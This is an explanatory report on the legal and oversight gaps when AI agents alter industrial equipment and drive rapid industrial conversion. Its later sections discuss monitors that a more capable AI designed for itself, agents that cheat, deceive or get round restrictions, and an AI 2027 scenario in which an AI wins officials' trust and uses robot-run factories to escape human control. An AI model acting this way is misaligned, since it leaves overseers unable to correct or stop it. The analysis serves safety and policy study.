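A purchase can bring a process under OSHA's rule for the first time. Suppose a plant has 1,400 pounds of chlorine in one process, 100 pounds below the threshold. An agent orders a 150-pound cylinder early to save on delivery, which brings the total to 1,550 pounds. The employer now needs a hazard analysis, written operating procedures and training. Guidance attached to the rule suggests that small businesses order smaller shipments to stay below the threshold, but an agent that minimises delivery costs would tend to order larger ones.

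If the company's shares trade on a US exchange, the Securities Exchange Act also requires it to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorisation. A standing rule that lets the agent spend up to $10,000 can be a general authorisation, so nobody has to approve the seal individually. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must report on those controls.

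Under these laws, it would be a problem if the agent split a $27,000 purchase into three orders to get around its limit. The laws offer little protection against buying the wrong seal, because a purchase can be properly authorised and correctly recorded even if the part is useless. A federal judge also read these laws narrowly in 2024, ruling in the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the software company SolarWinds that "internal accounting controls" concern financial accounting and do not cover a company's cybersecurity controls in general.

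The company will usually have to pay for the seal its agent ordered. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The company can return the seal if the contract allows it, and may have a claim if the supplier described the seal wrongly.

### Changing the stirrer's speed

If the operating instructions specify 60 revolutions a minute, raising the speed to 90 requires management of change under OSHA's rule. If the new speed also changes the plant's safety information, such as its recorded safe limits, the employer must update that information and carry out a safety review before restarting. The rule requires the employer's change procedures to cover authorisation but lets the employer decide who can give it. A company could argue that this allows a second AI agent to approve the change, but the company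 would still be responsible for the result.

Most of the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and machines that reach the market earlier must comply with the 2006 directive it replaces, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The regulation covers the design and construction of machines, which it defines broadly as powered assemblies with at least one moving part. The stirrer is therefore machinery, although the tank around it may fall under separate pressure equipment rules.

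A later change to a machine can give the plant the duties of a manufacturer if it is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. The change can be physical or digital, so new settings or software can qualify. It qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

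In a turbulent liquid, the torque on a stirrer's shaft rises roughly with the square of its speed, so going from 60 to 90 revolutions a minute multiplies the torque by about 2.25 (1.5²). The legal consequences depend on what the manufacturer allowed and what the plant has to do about the extra load.

| Circumstances at 90 revolutions a minute | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's instructions allow up to 100 | No, because the manufacturer foresaw the speed |
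| The instructions allow only 75, but the existing protection is sufficient | No, because no further protection is necessary |
| The instructions allow only 75, and the shaft needs a stronger support to operate safely | Yes, because of mechanical strength |
| The instructions allow only 75, and the plant needs a new guard switch that its safety controller can't process without modification | Yes, because of the safety control system |

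Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine must meet all of a manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The assessment must show that the machine meets the regulation's health and safety requirements. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* notes that national bodies, manufacturers and safety experts previously had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment.

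Only a person or a company can be a manufacturer, so the agent can't take on these duties. If the plant's own agent changed the speed, the plant would normally be responsible. Responsibility is less clear if a software supplier runs the agent remotely and decides which changes it makes. The contract should name who will carry out the assessment, though it can't cancel duties the regulation imposes.

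A plant that retools can also become a manufacturer without modifying any single machine. The Machinery Regulation treats several machines as one if a company arranges and controls them to work as a whole. A company that builds machinery for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the Regulation. A drinks plant that puts a new palletiser and an old packer under shared control could therefore have built a new machine in the legal sense.

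The regulation should make some changes easier to trace. New machines must collect evidence of interventions in software that matters for safety, and keep a log of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. Authorities can request this log to check compliance. The log covers the machine's software, so an investigator would still need the agent's own records to find out why the agent chose 90 revolutions a minute.

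Plants have little official help with these rules so far. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the compliance software company IBF Solutions, reports that the European Commission had published only four chapters of its own guide by mid-November 2026. One covers cybersecurity and control systems, and the others cover seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. None covers substantial modification, and the drafting group had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding, but companies and inspectors rely on such guides to interpret the law.

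### AI safety systems in machines

Suppose the plant also installs an AI system that stops the stirrer when it detects a dangerous vibration. The system's purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component. If the law requires an outside body to assess the system, it is also high-risk.

The Omnibus moves most of the rules for such systems from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The French workplace-risk organisation EUROGIP says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation is now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, machines with AI safety systems must meet the regulation's general safety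 requirements, but not the more detailed ones.

The list of rules that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers companies that use high-risk AI. That article would have required the plant to keep the system's logs and assign trained people to oversee it. The manufacturer will have to design a machine that people can oversee, but the duty to provide those people must come from other law, such as national workplace safety rules.

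Pressure equipment remains under the AI Act. From August 2028, the AI system protecting a reactor's stirrer could therefore fall under the Machinery Regulation, while the one protecting its tank falls under the AI Act. If the plant converts a general-purpose agent into the tank's safety system, it takes on the duties of that system's provider. The original provider must then supply documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the Omnibus removes this obligation if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which gives providers a good reason to include that restriction in every contract.

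The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a new set of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk AI. The code helps show which assessors are qualified to examine an agent, but it doesn't make every agent high-risk.

### Who pays for the damage

Suppose the faster stirrer breaks its shaft, injures a worker and destroys the reactor. In the US, the worker would normally receive workers' compensation and usually couldn't sue the employer for negligence. The worker might still be able to sue the stirrer's manufacturer or the agent's supplier, but would have to show that the product was defective or that the company being sued was negligent.

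The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective agent without proving negligence. A company that substantially modifies a machine outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. Claims between employees and employers still depend partly on national law.

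The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the plant would have to recover the cost of the reactor from its insurer or another company, usually under a contract. If the reactor costs €5 million and the software contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of €60,000, the plant could recover at most 1.2% of its loss from the supplier, unless the law overrides the limit.

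The plant's claim against the supplier also depends on the plant's own conduct. The claim would be weak if the plant let the agent change the speed when the supplier's manual prohibited it. It would be much stronger if the agent broke a limit that the supplier had promised it would obey. In both cases, the decision record would help establish what the agent was allowed to do.

### Agent standards in the United States and China

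The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and so are most US government standards for AI. NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its early work was on agents' security and how to verify their identity and permissions. A standard could help the stirrer's controller confirm which agent sent a command, but plants would have to adopt it only if a regulation or contract required it.

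China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other departments issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets a target of 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents by 2027, along with 500 typical uses and 100 high-quality industrial datasets. The plan promotes agents in steelmaking, chemicals and other industries, and calls for machine tools that make and carry out more decisions on their own.

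The plan's safety provisions are less specific than its targets. It calls for a graded system for managing agents and says officials should "explore" ways to register them, verify their identity and control their access. It encourages companies to test industrial models regularly for accuracy, robustness and hallucination (plausible but false output). It also advises them to monitor inputs and outputs and to try out models in real production before relying on them. MIIT states that enterprises bear the main responsibility.

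The plan contains no general requirement for a person to approve an agent's changes to equipment, but Chinese companies must still follow existing laws on data security, cybersecurity and workplace safety. The plan recommends that companies start using agents in business management and design before moving on to production, which would give them some experience before agents affect machines.

Local governments are helping to fund the plan. In July 2026, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission offered up to 10 million yuan for security systems for industrial models and agents, and up to 20 million yuan for core technologies such as industrial models, agents and software. Subsidies may help companies build better protections, but they don't require a plant to use them.

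### Is existing law enough?

A clear advantage of existing law is that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. The plant has to pay for the seal, keep up with inspections and assess a substantial modification just as it would if an employee had made the decision. Rules written for the change itself also don't go out of date whenever a new kind of software appears. A separate law for agents could duplicate existing reviews, and the EU cited overlap with its machinery rules as a reason for moving AI in machinery out of the AI Act.

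This argument works well for one large change at a hazardous plant. Raising the stirrer's speed by 50% in a single step would probably trigger a review under OSHA's rule and could require a new conformity assessment in the EU. Another law requiring approval for the same change might add paperwork without making the reactor much safer.

The argument is weaker for gradual changes. If the agent raises the stirrer's speed by 5% at a time, nine steps take it from 60 to about 93 revolutions a minute, and each step may seem too small to need a stronger shaft. The EU's definition refers to "a modification" and doesn't specify how to count a series of them. OSHA's rule has no exemption for small changes, but a plant could set a speed range in its operating instructions wide enough that most steps no longer count as changes. Periodic audits are a slow remedy, because an agent that makes 400 changes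 a week would make about 62,000 between two audits three years apart.

Decisions that involve several companies are harder still. Suppose the seal maker's agent switches to a cheaper rubber that meets the maker's specification. A distributor's agent lists the new seal as equivalent, and the plant's agent buys it as a replacement in kind. Each company can show that its agent followed a specification, but nobody has checked whether the rubber withstands the solvent. OSHA can hold the plant responsible for using an unsuitable part, but its process-safety rule doesn't require the seal maker to warn every plant that uses its product.

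Financial losses can spread further than legal responsibility. If the leak stops resin production, a furniture factory two links down the supply chain may have to close for a week. The factory has no contract with the seal maker, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract with each other. A press maker would face the same problem if it hired trainees because its customers' agents had misread a temporary rise in demand. Those customers might owe cancellation fees, but they would not normally have to pay the cost of dismissing the trainees.

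The disagreement partly depends on whether the threat of liability makes companies check enough in advance. The threat should work best when an accident would be expensive and easy to trace to one decision, and less well when the damage comes from many small decisions or falls mostly on other companies. Without adequate logs, an injured worker or a customer may not be able to prove what went wrong, so the company responsible may have less reason to prevent it.

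To fill these gaps without licensing every agent, regulators could require plants to measure each change against the last reviewed setting and to keep decision records for agents that alter safety-related equipment. Buyers can already require suppliers by contract to announce a change of material before shipping it, but a small plant may lack the bargaining power to get that clause from a large supplier.

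## Could oversight keep up with rapid AI-directed industrial conversion?

Legal duties and plant reviews only help if people have time to carry them out. Some researchers expect AI to convert and expand industry too quickly for that. The closest precedent is the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making aircraft engines, aircraft parts and, in a few plants, complete aircraft.

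### How car makers converted to aircraft

In October 1940, William Knudsen, a car executive who was organising defence production for the US government, asked the car industry to make parts for 12,000 bombers. The companies were more prosperous than at any time since 1929, and none would convert its factories unless its competitors did too. They said that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. By June 1942, about 66% of the tools were doing war work, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

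After the attack on Pearl Harbor settled the argument, the War Production Board stopped the production of cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, and the industry finished most of its conversion by June. But the whole process took longer than those five months. Car makers had begun building new engine and bomber plants in 1940 and 1941, mostly with government money, and plants took a long time to reach full output.

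| Project | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switching a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
| Expanding a working plant | About 21 months |

Converting an engine factory took as long as building one because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building.

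Ford's new plant at Willow Run, Michigan, had the best-known troubles. Ford planned to build B-24 bombers the way it built cars, on an assembly line that depended on a fixed design. The government kept changing the design, and each change required slow, expensive work on the line, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The plant also struggled to keep workers. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told visiting senators that more than 10,000 workers had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). Critics called the plant "Will it Run". It delivered its first bombers in September 1942 and reached its peak of 428 a month almost two years later.

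The programme as a whole succeeded. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, describes how the Army reconciled mass production with constant design changes. Assembly lines built standard aircraft, and separate modification centres then altered them. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

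### Who supervised the conversion

The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, which gave it the right to supervise much of the work. The Army Air Forces pressed companies to replace inefficient executives, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman visited Ford's Willow Run plant in 1942 and 1943. In September 1943, the Army's Materiel Command seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management. Officials decided against it but put strong pressure on Ford, apparently with good results.

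Even with this much access, the supervisors disagreed about why deliveries were late. In March 1943, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials.

They also set a target that companies could game. The White House wanted as many complete aircraft as possible, so some manufacturers kept to their delivery schedules by neglecting spare parts. In May 1941, one fighter group had about 30% of its aircraft out of service for lack of parts. That summer, the Air Corps was taking spares from about a fifth of its new aircraft. *The Production Record* puts most of the blame on the Army, which had not ordered enough parts.

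An industry can also convert efficiently to the wrong product. In December 1940, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that car makers use their idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. Reuther was right that the companies had understated how much they could convert. But the Army was short of bombers, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that freezing 1940 designs for production on that scale might have been disastrous.

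### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a much larger conversion. It assumes that AI can already do people's cognitive work and describes three stages that follow. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots do all the physical work, and finally controls nanotechnology, machines that build things at a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and have limited confidence in its conclusions.

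In the first stage, they estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The second comes from the gap between top firms and average ones. The third assumes that people who lose office jobs move to manual work. Forethought does not say how long the rise would take, but suggests that AI direction could in principle spread quite quickly, with AI systems watching workers through phone cameras and advising them as they work.

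Multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice, because top firms produce more partly by employing better workers. Extra workers also need equipment, so a press shop that doubles its staff will not make twice as many panels if its presses already run day and night. Tenfold is therefore better read as a rough upper estimate than as a forecast.

In the second stage, growth depends on how long robots and their factories take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. First, US manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as the capital it already has. They expect better management by AI to cut that to a year or less. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen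 this to one or two years because new factories are expensive to build quickly, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace some of the human labour in making robots. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they put the first doublings at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

They then expect doubling to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Experience in other industries suggests to them that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doublings take *T* years each and the rate doubles after every *n* of them, the total time for all later doublings is

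*nT*(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*nT*

With *T* at one year and *n* at three, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. Raising *n* to five changes the six years to ten, so the conclusion depends heavily on a learning rate that nobody has measured well for robots.

For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar consider doubling times of days or weeks possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that an industrial system that has to make presses and computer chips could do the same.

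### Factory conversion in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which much of this happens within three years. The scenario has two endings, and the account of factories comes from the one in which companies and governments keep racing. The paper presents the scenario as a best guess and warns that uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

By mid-2028 in this story, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 advises the US government, and China has a rival system. Both countries create special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI act as central planner. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere build the factories, following instructions from Agent-5 on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

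Kokotajlo and colleagues compare AI-directed conversion to the wartime conversion, but expect it to go faster because superintelligent systems would manage it. In their scenario, the zones reach mass production in about a year, while converting a car engine factory during the war took almost two. They point out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is a weak guide to how fast factories could copy themselves, because cars can't be used to build another factory, which needs presses, dies and controllers, each with its own suppliers.

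When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. The group shortened its forecasts again later in 2026. These changes are about software, so they are little evidence of how long it takes to fill a factory with machine tools.

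### Machines, energy and materials

During the Second World War, companies with nearly unlimited orders still had to wait for equipment. The aircraft maker Martin was supposed to have all the machine tools for its Omaha plant by 1 January 1942, but it had only half. Smelters could make enough aluminium in total, but aircraft makers ran short of particular forms, such as forgings and high-strength sheet. Faster design, which Prometheus is working on, would not have supplied the missing machine tools, forgings or sheet.

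*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Binder used 2017 US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. If machines did all the work and nearly all output went into making more machines, physical output could double about every year. People now consume about four-fifths of output, partly because there would be no workers to staff many more factories.

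Binder also included construction delays and found that output would still double in well under two years. A simpler calculation shows why delays do less harm than one might expect. Suppose capacity would double every year if new machines arrived immediately, which is a continuous growth rate *a* of 0.69. If each machine takes *τ* years to arrive, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*)

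Doubling takes about 1.8 years with the 18-month lead time that Anderson and colleagues assume for machines, and about 2.4 years with a three-year lead time. Long lead times therefore slow this kind of growth considerably but don't stop it.

The start would be slower, because few autonomous robots exist and the tools to make them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs matter little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times over, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

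These results are good evidence against the claim that machines wear out too fast, or need too much steel, to reproduce themselves quickly. They don't show when AI will be able to do all the work, because the calculation assumes it already can. The model also assumes that every machine goes where it is useful. If agents mistake a temporary rise in demand for a lasting one and order presses nobody needs, real growth will be slower than the model's.

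### Skills, stubborn tasks and permits

Much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is not recorded in any table. Wartime aircraft makers could hire thousands of unskilled workers, but they still needed skilled people to supervise them. One study cited in *The Production Record* found that the time companies took to build effective management was one of the main limits on expansion. AI could learn some of these skills by watching workers. But it would need to see enough mistakes, such as cracked castings, to learn how to prevent them, and a new process has no history of mistakes to study.

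Binder argues that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not matter much at first. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is checking pressure vessels, and only one worker in 1,000 knows how, labour would run short far sooner.

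Permits could delay construction for years, especially for power lines and chemical plants. Binder replies that if one country refuses to allow construction, another will accept it because the profits would be enormous. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage for similar reasons. Industry could plausibly avoid delays this way, which should worry anyone who relies on permits for safety. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones grow quickly partly because governments have removed the reviews.

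### How quickly reviewers fall behind

Suppose 50 reviewers each check four changes a day, or 200 in total. Agents start by making 200 changes a day, and the number doubles every three months. After *t* months, the same reviewers can check a share of

200 / (200 × 2^(*t*/3)) = 2^(−*t*/3)

| Time | Changes a day | Share that 50 people can check | Reviewers needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
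| Start | 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 6 months | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| 1 year | 3,200 | 6.25% | 800 |
| 2 years | 51,200 | 0.4% | 12,800 |

After a year, the oversight gap is 3,000 changes a day. Doubling every three months is an assumption, much faster than the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought estimate for machines. Decisions could grow faster than machines, because an agent can reschedule the same press many times a day. Even if decisions doubled only once a year, the reviewers' share would fall to 6.25% after four years.

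Physical delays in conversion also give reviewers time to cancel machine orders, if the contracts allow it. Oversight is therefore likely to fall behind first on schedules, routine purchases and machine settings, and last on new buildings.

### More automated review

If AI auditors read every change and passed 5% on to people, the 50 reviewers would receive 160 changes a day after one year, which they could handle. But if the number of changes kept growing at the same rate, the reviewers would be overloaded again about a month later. By the end of the second year, the auditors could pass on only one change in 256 without overloading the reviewers, who would then have no time left to sample the changes the auditors had cleared.

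The auditors would have to become much more accurate as the work grew, and people would have less and less evidence that the auditors had improved enough. In *AI 2027*, older AI systems officially monitor Agent-5, but they are less capable than Agent-5, which designed much of the monitoring. Using auditors from several developers would help less if one system were far more capable than all the others.

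The AI Futures Project recommends a version of this in *AI 2040*, its 2026 plan for governments. Systems from other companies and countries would watch each AI and refer anything suspicious to people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its writer, Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, expects such controls to work for AI at the level of the best human experts, but not for a true superintelligence. The plan therefore postpones building one until about 2040.

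### Slower conversion

The same plan would limit how fast industry grows. Governments would confine AI-driven industry to special zones and issue a limited number of robot permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan, quotes a cap of fourfold growth a year in robots and computing, and a US limit of 80 million robots in 2032. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, instead gives the cap as one doubling a year.

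If changes grow in step with robots, the 50 reviewers would cover half of them after a year of doubling under the stricter cap, but only a quarter after fourfold growth. For reviews to keep up, governments would have to tie the number of permits to the number of trained reviewers, or plants would have to limit how many changes their agents can make.

Complying with a cap would also be expensive. The plan's estimate for a permit is around $200,000 per robot, and the commentary's writer expects an even higher price. At those prices, a company could make a lot of money by hiding robots. The writer considers the cap the hardest part of the plan to negotiate, since each country would want a larger share.

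### Inspection rights

Under the plan, participating countries could monitor one another's industrial zones, as they would monitor data centres. Data centres are easier to monitor because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of those already sold. Robots use motors, batteries and sensors similar to those in cars. Many companies make these parts, so governments could not control the supply through a few factories.

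Inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites. Of 290 aircraft plants that the US government sponsored during World War II, 61 accounted for three-quarters of its spending on land and buildings. But one estimate puts the number of subcontractors supplying the plants above 162,000, and an inspector at the main plant might never learn that a small supplier's AI agent had changed an alloy.

The wartime government could inspect plants and threaten to take them over because it had paid for them. If private investors pay for a rapid conversion, legislation or permit conditions will have to give inspectors those powers. Inspectors will also need the power to stop work quickly. The proposal to take over Willow Run came a year after the plant built its first bomber, and in that time the output of a factory that doubled production every three months would have grown 16-fold.

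### Keeping key plants under separate control

A country could keep agents from controlling the plants that the rest of industry depends on most, such as power stations, chip factories and makers of machine tools. Agents could still advise there, but people would approve each change, and the plants would have their own controllers and safety systems. This would give up some growth, but it would let people slow or stop expansion elsewhere. Even if agents ordered other factories to keep expanding, they could not do so for long without new machine tools and electricity.

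The separation has to cover supplies as well as software. If a power station depends on spare parts from a factory that an agent runs, the agent could shut the station down without access to its controls. Planners would also have to decide early which plants are essential, because robot factories could become as important as power stations within a few years.

### New factories as a route to AI takeover

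Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion could allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. AI systems now need people to generate electricity, make chips and repair servers, and a system that turned against people would lose all of this. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still "pull the plug". Once robots under its direction do the repairs and run the mines, it no longer needs human cooperation, and its factories can also make weapons.

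For this to happen, the AI would need goals that conflict with human survival or control, and would have to keep pursuing them across many copies of itself for several years. It would also have to run a complete supply chain, because one missing product, such as a lubricant that only human-run plants make, would leave it dependent on people. People would also have to miss the danger or be unable to act on it. These conditions are linked, because a system capable enough to run every industry would probably also be good at hiding its intentions.

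The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Current agents sometimes cheat, deceive suppliers and get around restrictions, so it is reasonable to assume that monitoring could fail. But none of those cases shows an AI pursuing power over years, and no AI runs anything close to a complete supply chain. *AI 2027* describes in detail how the conditions could come together, but that detail isn't evidence that they will.

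The order of events in the scenario also complicates the argument, because checks on factories alone would have come too late. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the last plausible chance for human control in December 2027, before the zones exist. By then, Agent-5 has won the trust of the officials who will approve the factories, and it seldom needs to break a rule. The new infrastructure then makes the loss of control permanent. Such checks would matter more if AI became capable of running industry before it gained that much influence over governments.

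People could misuse the same infrastructure even if AI always obeyed them. Binder points out that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. A ruler whose robots supplied money and weapons would need citizens much less. Reviewers who checked only whether agents followed instructions would approve every step of such a buildup, so someone also has to be able to refuse the instructions.
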